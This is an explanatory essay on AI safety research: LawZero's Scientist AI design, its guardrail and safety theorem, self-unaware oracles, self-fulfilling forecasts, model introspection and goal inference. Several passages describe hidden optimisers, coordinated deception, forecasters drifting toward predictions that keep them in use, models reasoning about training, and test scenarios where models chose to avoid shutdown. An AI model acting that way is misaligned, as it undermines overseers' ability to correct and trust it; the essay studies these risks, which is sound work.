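In consequence-invariant training, no signal depends on the effects of the system's deployed answers. This rule covers the score, the way the training algorithm adjusts the parameters, and the choice among saved versions of the model. Developers could easily break it when choosing a version. If they released five versions of a forecaster and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they would favour any version that made its own forecasts come true.

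The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, someone could ask how likely a fuel shortage is if the predictor announces one. During training, the score for that answer depends on how closely it matches the posterior calculated from a fixed set of records, not on whether drivers later queue at the pumps. Developers can add events from after deployment to the records for a later training run, as ordinary evidence.

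The safety case also requires that the results of deployment not influence which future predictors are selected. Commercial competition violates this condition. A company that kept developing whichever version its customers liked best would break it, even if every training run complied.

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of consequence-invariance as well. It concerns ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the same predictor with the futures relabelled, and J is the training score, then the score is consequence-invariant if

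J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such relabelling. The adjustments made during training must have the same symmetry. Bengio and colleagues proved that the Bayesian posterior has it too. They don't demand it of every half-trained predictor, since the random errors of an untrained network already break it.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because if it pushes up at +3, it must push down equally hard at −3. But it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available. A real outcome, such as a particular power plant staying open, may have no equally likely mirror image, in which case the mathematical condition would do little to stop the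 predictor from favouring it.

The informal rule is broader because it forbids developers from rewarding any outcome. Bengio and co-authors argue that the most typical way of breaking it would also break the mathematical condition, but they leave the exact relationship between the two to future work. They also acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify the mathematical condition by watching a system's behavior.

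### The scaffold and the guardrail

The predictor gives probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. The scaffold handles everything else, such as searching a database, running a tool or deciding whether to release an answer. So the whole system may still be an agent, but its goals should be in code that people can read and audit.

The guardrail is the part of the scaffold that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high. People first specify a harmful event. For each proposed answer, the guardrail gets from the predictor the probability p of that event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the guardrail withholds it.

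Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the answer is withheld and 0.4 per cent if it is released. Releasing it raises the odds of harm about fourfold, and the log-odds by about 1.39. An α of 0.7 allows the odds only to roughly double, so nobody would see the answer.

This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a resident asks whether a smell could be a gas leak, withholding the answer may be the most dangerous choice, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If 20 answers each raise the odds of the same harm by 10 per cent, each passes on its own, but together they can raise the odds almost sevenfold. The safety case therefore also limits the total risk from all the answers that the guardrail releases, and assumes that even a perfect predictor would stay within that limit.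 Designers would have to check this assumption for each system, perhaps by giving it a risk budget.

A more basic difficulty is that the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated the danger of its answers would make the guardrail ineffective. The safety theorem addresses this possibility.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

With unlimited computing power, training would in theory produce the exact posterior. Real training stops earlier and produces an imperfect predictor. The theorem concerns the probability that this predictor is dangerous, meaning that its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the limit on total risk even with the guardrail in place.

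Bengio and co-authors group all possible predictors into bands according to their training score, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. They then show that at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, when the networks' parameters are still random, some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training can make dangerous predictors more common within a band by a factor of at most C_bad.

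Before training, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad times R_shell. This bound holds for every band, so it holds however training distributes predictors among the bands.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10 million untrained networks is dangerous in the band with moderate errors, and 1 in 25 million in the band with small errors. R_shell is then the larger fraction, 1 in 10 million. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 50 times more common within a band, the chance of ending up with one is at most 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000. But if training could make them 10 million times more common, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would not limit the risk.

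| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds, provided that training multiplies the dangerous fraction of each band by no more than C_bad | Proved |
| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The posterior's own guarded answers stay within the limit on total risk | Assumed |

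The theorem therefore organises the safety argument, but the reassurance has to come from the statements that nobody has proved.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements about each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

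However, the number is so small because the errors are assumed to be independent, and that assumption is unrealistic. All of a network's answers come from the same parameters, so a single blind spot can cause thousands of errors at once. A predictor that did not recognise growing emotional dependence would misjudge most of those 10,000 moments for the same reason. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common than their geometric argument suggests if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely without scoring worse.

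The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training receives no signal about harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could favour them only through an accidental correlation between danger and something it does reward, such as accuracy. But that correlation can still be strong. For example, a network that became better at planning might predict human plans more accurately and also become more capable of coordinated deception.

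Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not establish it. R_shell is particularly hard to estimate in the bands that matter most, because it concerns untrained networks that happen to predict well, which are far too rare to find by random sampling.

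### Hidden optimisers, unspoken beliefs and self-affecting forecasts

Training might produce a network that contains a hidden optimiser, a process that searches for ways to bring about some outcome even though the training score never rewarded doing so. In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and that each extra bit of length halves its initial probability, so 10 extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely initially. Any computing power that a network used to pursue hidden goals would also be unavailable for prediction.

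This reply is weaker than the figure suggests. A predictor that understands people must already represent how schemers plan, so using that knowledge might take very few extra bits. The penalty also applies to the theories the network describes, whereas a hidden optimiser would be in the network's own parameters. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat. In the safety case, they add that a hidden optimiser would still have to cause the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous predictor, so the bound covers it. That is correct, but the reply is then only as strong as the arguments about R_shell and C_bad.

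A predictor may also not report everything it has inferred. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world, rather than what a person would say about it. Suppose that a water tank's gauge is stuck at half full. A network trained on the plant's records might infer the true level, because this helps it predict when the tank will overflow. But if it learned to answer questions by imitating operators, it will output "half full", as an operator reading the gauge would. Probabilities that look honest do not solve the problem if they are probabilities of what someone would say, rather than of how full the tank is.

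The Scientist AI design partly addresses this problem. Contextualisation separates "the operator reported that the tank was half full" from "the tank was half full", and users ask their questions in the second form. The Explainer must also express its reasoning in sentences whose probabilities affect the final answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should then produce inconsistent probabilities and a worse score.

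Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network cannot express in words may stay hidden. They argue that the safety theorem does not require this problem to be fully solved, because a hidden belief is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors about harm.

The predictor may also not interpret factual statements as people do. It might learn to treat "the tank was half full" as something closer to "a competent operator would conclude that the tank was half full". The two agree in almost every training record and differ mainly when instruments or experts are wrong, which is when an independent answer would be most valuable. Bengio and co-authors expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning because it explains more observations more simply. They treat this as a premise to test, for example by comparing the predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether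 they ask about a fact or a claim.

Forecasts that affect their own truth raise a different difficulty, because several answers may be self-consistent and the evidence does not favour any of them. The predictor only estimates what would happen if a given answer were announced. The scaffold then uses written criteria to choose which answer to announce. Under the safety case, the scaffold may pick the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, while Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the one that commits least about the future.

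A scaffold that chooses the least harmful answer is choosing based on outcomes, so it is an agent in a limited sense. People can inspect its criterion, as they can with Heitzig's rule for reporting a range, but the method relies on estimates for announcements that nobody ever makes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring these estimates are accurate is an open problem.

### What the safety case leaves out

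The safety case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse, since an honest predictor could give accurate help to someone who intends harm. The theorem's measure of danger also depends on the posterior, so if the records contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that ignores the hazard will not count as dangerous.

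Bengio and colleagues also set aside questions designed to trick the predictor, deliberate tampering with its data and the effects of several predictors interacting. They expect contextualisation to help with some of these attacks. For example, a web page that tells the AI to ignore its instructions would enter the system only as a record that the page contained those words. But they have not shown that contextualisation would be enough.

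The theorem's most important omission is agents built on top of the predictor. In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues explain how easily someone could build one. A program asks the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carries it out, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The user supplies the goal and the program supplies the memory, so the predictor needs no goals of its own. They conclude that technical guardrails, security and laws would all be needed to prevent this. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions, so its own plans go beyond what the theorem covers.

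### What LawZero has built so far

The published safety case describes a system that LawZero is still developing. It specifies what contextualisation must achieve but does not include a finished algorithm, and it leaves testing of its main assumptions to future work. In 2025, Bengio and co-authors noted that researchers had tried the methods for approximating the posterior only on specialised subjects, with theories short enough for fairly small networks. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ongoing work that tests each component at increasing scales. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate core components at scale.

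LawZero's short-term plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail for other AI systems is easier to carry out but has weaker support from the theory. The existing model has already learned by imitating people, whereas the safety case requires a predictor trained from the start on contextualised text. Tests of the adapted model could show whether contextualisation improves accuracy, and Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence of comparative safety. But these tests could not show that dangerous predictors are rare among networks trained from scratch.

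It is also unknown how capable a full Scientist AI would be. LawZero says in its press release that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible within the design, because moving closer to the posterior improves both, but the predictor might still be less capable than language models trained by imitation and reward. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions with the same data and computing power, but they say they have not verified this by experiment. A much less capable predictor would also be less useful as a guardrail, because they require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

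## What a model of itself is, and whether an adviser can do without one

The Scientist AI treats its own answers as interventions and can estimate their consequences. The case for its safety relies on training that never rewards it for those consequences. Another approach is to build an adviser without the knowledge that it is part of the world, since it could then hardly plan to change the world through its answers. Whether anyone could build such an adviser depends on which kind of self-knowledge it has to lack.

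### Four levels of self-model

A self-model, or a system's representation of itself, can exist at four levels:

1. Effects: what the system's outputs bring about.
2. Abilities: what the system can and cannot do, and how reliable it is.
3. Description: what kind of thing the system is, where it runs and who uses it.
4. Identity: that the thing in the description is the system itself.

A program can have a description of itself without identity, which is the link between that description and the program using it. Suppose the forecasting program in Building 7 receives a notice that technicians will switch off "the forecasting program in Building 7" on Saturday. With a description alone, it can predict that Building 7 will issue no forecast that day, just as it might predict that a shop will close. It needs identity to work out that it has to finish its own weekend forecast by Friday. *Lessons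 from a Chimp* (2025) makes the same distinction between third-party and first-party understanding. A model may have information about how people test language models in general, but it needs first-party understanding to behave differently when it is being tested.

Four familiar systems differ in which levels they have.

| System | Effects | Abilities | Description | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
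| Simple thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Weather service | Usually not | Yes, if it tracks its errors | Possible, but not needed | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Slightly, if it budgets its time | No | No |
| Chatbot | Yes, in general terms | Partly | Yes | Apparently, at least in some uses |

A simple thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heater on or off. Its designers knew that the heater warms the room, but nothing inside the thermostat represents this. A more advanced thermostat might learn how long the room takes to warm up and start the heater early. It represents the effects of its output but has no description of itself. A weather service represents the air and the sea. If it records its past errors and widens its forecast margins to match, it also represents its own abilities. Its data might even include its computing centre as a building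 that warms the surrounding air, without identifying it as the place where the forecast is being made.

When a chatbot introduces itself correctly, this is weak evidence that it has a model of itself, because it has read a great deal about language models and its developers usually tell it which one it is. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, that a model may accurately call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its developers trained it to. A better test is whether the fact changes what the model does, as the notice about Saturday would.

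The levels are not a ranking, because a chess engine has the first without the third. Other schemes do rank self-knowledge. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, into five ascending levels. The lowest is recognising that one is an AI, and the highest includes predicting one's own behaviour. But a laptop that estimates its remaining battery life predicts its own behaviour to some extent, without any representation of what a laptop is.

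None of the four levels implies that a system is conscious, in the sense that it feels like something to be that system. The laptop presumably feels nothing about its battery, and a newborn baby can presumably feel pain long before it can describe itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines situational awareness by what a system's outputs show, and states that this definition assumes nothing about subjective experience.

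### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed an adviser with no identity. It would learn a world model by predicting hidden pieces of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet. Neither the system nor the consequences of its outputs would have a special place in that model. The model could still include a description of the system. If the system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it could not conclude that the project was "me". Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, and compared this to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is".

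An adviser without a model of itself could not understand that a question was addressed to it, so ordinary code would have to query its model of the world. To find a cure for cancer, the code would search for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy, and people could then try the combination themselves.

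Byrnes's argument that this would be safe has four steps:

1. To steer the world on purpose, a system must choose an output because of what it expects that output to cause.
2. It can do this only if it represents the output as its own and represents a causal path from there to the result.
3. A self-unaware system represents the world, but does not represent any output as its own.
4. It therefore cannot choose answers in order to deceive people, acquire resources or keep itself running.

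An answer might still have such effects by accident, but Byrnes expected this to happen no more often than by chance. Programmers might secure step 3 by labeling some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then verifying that the code never mixes them. This resembles the proof for the seL4 kernel, which also concerns where information can flow. But a trained network's parameters don't carry labels like the explicit partitions in a kernel's code.

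Byrnes recognised that a scenario in which cancer had ended could leave out something vital, such as a plague that had killed everyone. Byrnes's remedy was to check that the scenario was not absurdly improbable and to ask follow-up questions, such as how the therapy would affect lifespan. The answers might be wrong, but the system would not have chosen them to mislead.

Byrnes later withdrew two supporting examples. The first was that any program that takes an input, performs a fixed calculation and gives an output must be self-unaware. A commenter replied that a program trained by reward to choose actions can also be a fixed calculation. The second involved Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of some data and favours the shorter ones. Byrnes had claimed that the resulting world model would never contain the statement that it was a computer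 running Solomonoff induction, but conceded that this was not obvious. The method selects a predictive program, and that program might have a self-model even though the method has none.

The second correction is more damaging because it also applies to neural networks. Engineers understand the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, but that isn't enough for them to know what the finished network represents.

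### Whether training would produce the missing knowledge

One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but doubted that anyone could build one. A system often predicts the world better if it models its own effects on it. If a forecaster's warnings send drivers to petrol stations, a version that accounts for the effect of its own warnings can predict the queues, while one that doesn't will keep underestimating them. Training for accuracy would then favour the version with the self-model.

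The strength of this objection depends on the training data. In an archive that predates the system, none of the events result from its answers, so recognising itself would bring no such advantage. The advantage appears when developers keep training the system on records from after people have read its forecasts. A second commenter suggested removing all information that the system had influenced, but doubted that this would work. The commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from customer data to meet the European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow each customer down to about three people.

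Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data this way would be very hard, and preferred to keep self-knowledge out of the world model by design. The first commenter replied that nobody knows how to do that. This is still true, since nobody has built a general predictor with a verified separation of the kind Byrnes described.

Other commenters argued that a system can be dangerous without any self-model. Suppose several companies run forecasters and tend to shut down those whose forecasts make them look unnecessary. After a few years, the surviving forecasters will tend to make predictions that keep them in use, although none of them has a model of itself. Byrnes distinguished systems that stumble on a useful action and repeat it, as bacteria do through evolution, from systems that find it by planning. Byrnes argued that only planning can produce a complicated and harmful strategy at the first attempt.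 This is plausible, but in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues studied, selection among learners was enough to change users' interests. Consequence-invariant training rules out that kind of selection, but self-unawareness does not.

Another commenter thought the proposal focused on the wrong property. On this view, a system is an agent if it chooses its text for the predicted consequences, and not if it merely reports its predictions, whether or not it stores the sentence "I am running on this computer." The commenter saw a lack of identity as useful only because it makes one kind of choice harder.

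### Self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness

Byrnes treated self-unawareness as something to engineer, but machine-learning systems might normally be unaware of themselves anyway. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a forum post responding to Demski's parable, argued that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself just as it would in any other data. The algorithm is like someone beginning to study neuroscience, who learns nothing about neurons merely from having a brain.

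Such a forecaster would not look for self-fulfilling answers by default. John_Maxwell contrasts it with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. The analyst realises that publishing this prediction would make investors sell, and so looks for one that would still come true once published. A program that only turns data into predictions does not take this extra step.

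A commenter called evhub disagreed, arguing that a network whose data contain enough information about itself has to model its own way of predicting. It would then hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. Training tends to favour simpler networks, so the two copies should merge, and evhub took this merging to be the sense of self that the dualist forecaster was supposed to lack. John_Maxwell answered that a system can find its own behaviour easy to predict without recognising itself as an entity. This seems right, since a program that reused its own machinery to predict an identical program would predict both equally well and still need something more to identify which one it was. But the merged machinery would give it an unusually accurate description of itself, so it would need only a small further step to recognise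 itself.

A forecaster can also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts with no self-model at all. Vanessa Kosoy demonstrated this in a comment on the post, using a model with two outcomes, A and B. When the forecaster predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The forecaster assumes that its predictions make no difference, and predicts each outcome as often as it believes that outcome occurs. If it predicts B with frequency f, the actual frequency of B is

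f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is slightly higher than f. A forecaster that starts at 50 per cent will see B happen 50.5 per cent of the time and raise its estimate. If it re-estimated the frequency after each long run of forecasts, it would predict B about 82 per cent of the time after 100 runs, and it would eventually predict almost nothing else.

Kosoy's forecaster picks its predictions at random because the single most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, though a typical sequence has about 60. Byrnes's query has the same problem, since the most probable detailed story of a cure may be a strange one.

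The follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several other ways this could happen. One is belief in other accurate predictors. Suppose that forecaster A builds its forecast like a story, revising it until every part is plausible. A minister in the story will consult forecaster B, which has always been right. If B's forecast in the story turns out wrong, the story looks implausible, so A changes either B's forecast or the events that follow. The revisions stop when B's forecast causes the events that make it true. A must expect B to be right, but it doesn't need to know anything about itself. The post's author later accepted that this might not always happen, because a change that fixes one part of a story can make another part implausible.

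Repeated use is a simpler route to a self-consistent forecast. If operators ask the same question every day, and each day's data include the previous forecast and people's reaction to it, the answers may settle on such a forecast, as repeated corrections did in the founder's case. Two forecasters with no record of themselves could also reach one by reading each other's output, like the two oracles that forecast semiconductor prices.

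The winner of the first post's $100 prize, a commenter called Bunthut, showed that even a crude description can cause trouble. Imagine a forecaster that believes "the box on the desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the forecaster. Someone asks it how likely her digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well she protects them, which depends on what the box tells her. The forecaster's belief implies that the box will announce the lowest probability that would come true, because people who distrust digital storage use more paper, and so more paperclips. The forecaster therefore announces that number, which makes its belief about the box correct.

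*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* proposes a remedy, which is to ask the forecaster what would happen if people ignored it and every other powerful predictor, present or future. Operators could then ask separately what would follow from a particular action. Byrnes had suggested a similar approach, asking for the least improbable scenario in which a group with no access to AI oracles finds a cure. Nobody could check the answers directly, which is also true of the predictions of a world without oracles that Rubi and Johannes discuss.

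Questions about actions have their own weakness. If people usually take an action because the box recommended it, a forecast that assumes the action is taken will also include whatever else the box tends to cause. To avoid this, Bunthut proposed asking only about actions that people would take immediately, before any further forecast could reach them. This would not help if many people consulted their own forecasters at the same time.

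### Why a complete self-simulation is impossible

A forecaster whose answers affect events might try to predict itself by simulating itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares two characters to explain why this simulation cannot be complete. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, so a complete model of it would have to include Emmy and the model in her head.

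Suppose a computer has a billion bits of memory. A complete record of an arbitrary state of that memory takes a billion bits, so it would fill the computer and leave no room for a program to read the record or for facts about the outside world. A running simulation of the computer would need even more memory, because the simulated computer must also be running a simulation of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

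A program can, however, contain its own complete source code, although it can't contain a complete running copy of everything it is doing. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in their examples.

*Embedded Agency* describes a second obstacle to an accurate self-model, which more memory would not remove. If builders look at any map of an unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be right, just as no forecast can be right about a person who defies every forecast he sees.

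Neither obstacle rules out an approximate self-model. A forecaster needs only a few bytes to record that its rain forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. If it detects that a detailed simulation of itself is using up its computing time, it can switch to a rougher one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that starts out uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment, and learns about both.

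The original AIXI, an idealised agent based on Solomonoff induction, cannot consider the hypothesis that its world contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments of a certain computable kind, and AIXI itself is not of that kind. This offers little support for the idea that an adviser could be unaware of itself, because real computers are computable, and a rough description such as "a machine in Mexico that answers questions" does not require an exact simulation.

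Detailed self-knowledge can even get in the way of good decisions. A common way to work out what would follow from an answer B is to calculate

P(outcome | B) = P(outcome and B) / P(B).

If the system is already certain that it will give answer A, then P(B) is zero and the formula is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar bill. By reasoning about its own code, the agent can prove that taking the 10 would leave it with nothing, and so it can end up taking the 5. The statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is logically true only because the agent never takes the 10. A system avoids this error if it estimates the effect of each possible answer without first predicting which one it will give.

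### What current models know about themselves

Language models have descriptions of themselves, and researchers have mainly asked whether they also have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Looking Inward*, training models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether the next number they gave would be even. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

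The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is more capable, which suggests that the facts were not all that mattered. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match. The method failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and the training did not help with other tests of self-awareness.

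Later studies disagree about how general this result is. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a question would change an answer, and each was as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Song and co-authors found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

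To test whether a model can introspect, Lindsey recorded the internal activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters. Lindsey then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the pattern was added at the right strength and location. In some cases the model reported the injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

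In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended. So the model was drawing on its earlier activity as well as on the text. Lindsey stresses that failures remained the norm, and makes no claim about human-like self-awareness or subjective experience.

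A model might detect that something is unusual without representing its own state as its own. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third condition, in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nobody injected the concept into its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even after instructions explaining the difference. However, *Latent Introspection* (2026) recovered up to 52 per cent of the maximum possible information about which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier in a conversation. Detecting that something was unusual would not be enough to identify the concept. The evidence therefore supports some access to internal states, but not a dedicated ability to monitor them.

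Models' broader statements about themselves are less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that these statements were mostly generic, and that more capable models were no better at describing their own behaviour across different situations.

These results are little evidence on whether an adviser can be self-unaware in Byrnes's sense, because a system can identify itself without introspection. A person can know that a medical file is their own without feeling what their liver is doing. Likewise, a model can learn from its instructions that it is the system answering the question, and combine that with what it has read about such systems. This ability matters more for safety than the ability to detect an injected concept.

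The evidence on that ability is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence conflicted, partly because a model may recognise a public test from memory rather than understand its situation. Observations from training suggest that more than memory is involved. Researchers at OpenAI found that, after reinforcement learning to improve a model's capabilities, its reasoning about how it was being judged was so elaborate in some scenarios that they struggled to tell whether it believed it was in training. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how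 its actions would shape future models, which draws on both effects and identity.

### Training without text about AI

A developer might hope to prevent such reasoning by removing text about AI from the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Alignment Pretraining*, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training text as being about AI or menacing non-human intelligences, and they replaced the flagged documents with others.

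They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. In scenarios based on articles about AI safety, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered one. In scenarios based on textbooks, the rates were 22 and 40 per cent. Adding text reduced misaligned choices more than removing it did. When invented documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1 per cent of the training text, the rate in the article scenarios fell from 45 to 9 per cent.

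What a model reads about AI therefore affects how it behaves when people address it as an AI. But the experiment didn't test whether a model can be kept unaware of itself, because the filtered model kept its basic knowledge of AI, the prompts told it that it was an AI assistant, and the reported rates measure its choices, not its knowledge of itself. A direct test would compare models trained with and without any information about AI, tell neither what it was, and check whether each used facts about "the program in Building 7" as facts about itself.

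Even a successful test would leave a practical problem, because some advisers need to know about AI to do their work. An adviser that forecasts rainfall doesn't, but one that forecasts electricity demand has to know about data centres and the AI systems running in them, and the computer it runs on may be in one of those data centres. Developers could still try to keep it from learning which computer is its own, but they would have to give up the now routine practice of telling a chatbot that it is an AI assistant.

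## Whether working out people's goals requires self-modelling

An adviser that doesn't know which computer is its own would still have to understand what the people who consult it want. Working this out from what they do or say is called goal inference. Suppose an operator asks how to silence the alarm on an overheating pump. Cutting the alarm's power would answer the question, but the operator almost certainly wants the pump to stop overheating. Most requests don't state the goal behind them, so an adviser that can't infer it will sometimes give a dangerous answer to the literal question.

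### Planning in reverse

The usual mathematical account of goal inference starts from planning. A planner begins with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer sees the actions and has to work back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by assuming that others choose reasonably efficient means to their ends. They used Bayes' rule:

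P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The first term on the right comes from a model of how people plan. In Baker and co-authors' model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). In a maze, an action has a higher value if it leaves the person closer to the goal. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the best action. The person moves at random when β is 0 and almost never takes a wrong turn when β is very high.

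Suppose that a visitor to a power station is equally likely to be heading for the control room or the canteen. A step to the left has a probability of 0.9 if the visitor wants the control room and 0.2 if the visitor wants the canteen. After one step to the left, the probability that the visitor wants the control room is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

If a second step to the left has the same probabilities, the figure rises to 0.405 / 0.425, or about 0.95.

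To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked destinations. At various points along the dot's path, participants rated how likely each destination was. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, they rated destination A almost twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap.

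The predictions of the best model, which allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96. The two differed mainly when the latest move was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. The gap between models was larger in a third experiment, in which participants saw several complete journeys and predicted the next one. A model in which the dot could have an intermediate stop reached 0.96, while the crude rule reached 0.54.

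These experiments were small and used very simple mazes, and a good match with people's ratings does not establish that their brains perform the calculation. But the experiments show that a short formula can reproduce human judgements about goals without referring to the observer.

### When the adviser caused the step

Leaving the observer out causes an error as soon as the observer gives advice. Suppose that the visitor went left because a screen in the corridor said to, and that visitors obey the screen with probability 0.9 whichever room they want. The step then has the same probability under both goals, so the right answer is still

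0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

An adviser that ignored its own influence would calculate a probability of 0.82 that the visitor wanted the control room after the visitor followed its advice once, and 0.95 after the second time. If it had suggested going left because it already suspected that the visitor wanted the control room, it would treat the visitor's obedience as confirmation.

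People follow advice only some of the time, so an adviser that ignores its own influence misreads them when they follow its advice but not when they refuse it. Suppose the screen says to go left, and half of visitors obey while the other half ignore it and walk towards the room they want. Visitors who want the control room now step left with probability 0.95, and those who want the canteen do so with probability 0.6, so a step left raises the probability that a visitor wants the control room only to 0.61. The probabilities of a step right are 0.05 and 0.4, so a step right lowers it to 0.11, the same as without advice, because only visitors who ignore the screen ever go right. In this model, refusing advice is as informative as acting unprompted, while following it is much less so. An adviser that overlooks its own influence will therefore overestimate how well its suggestions suit people.

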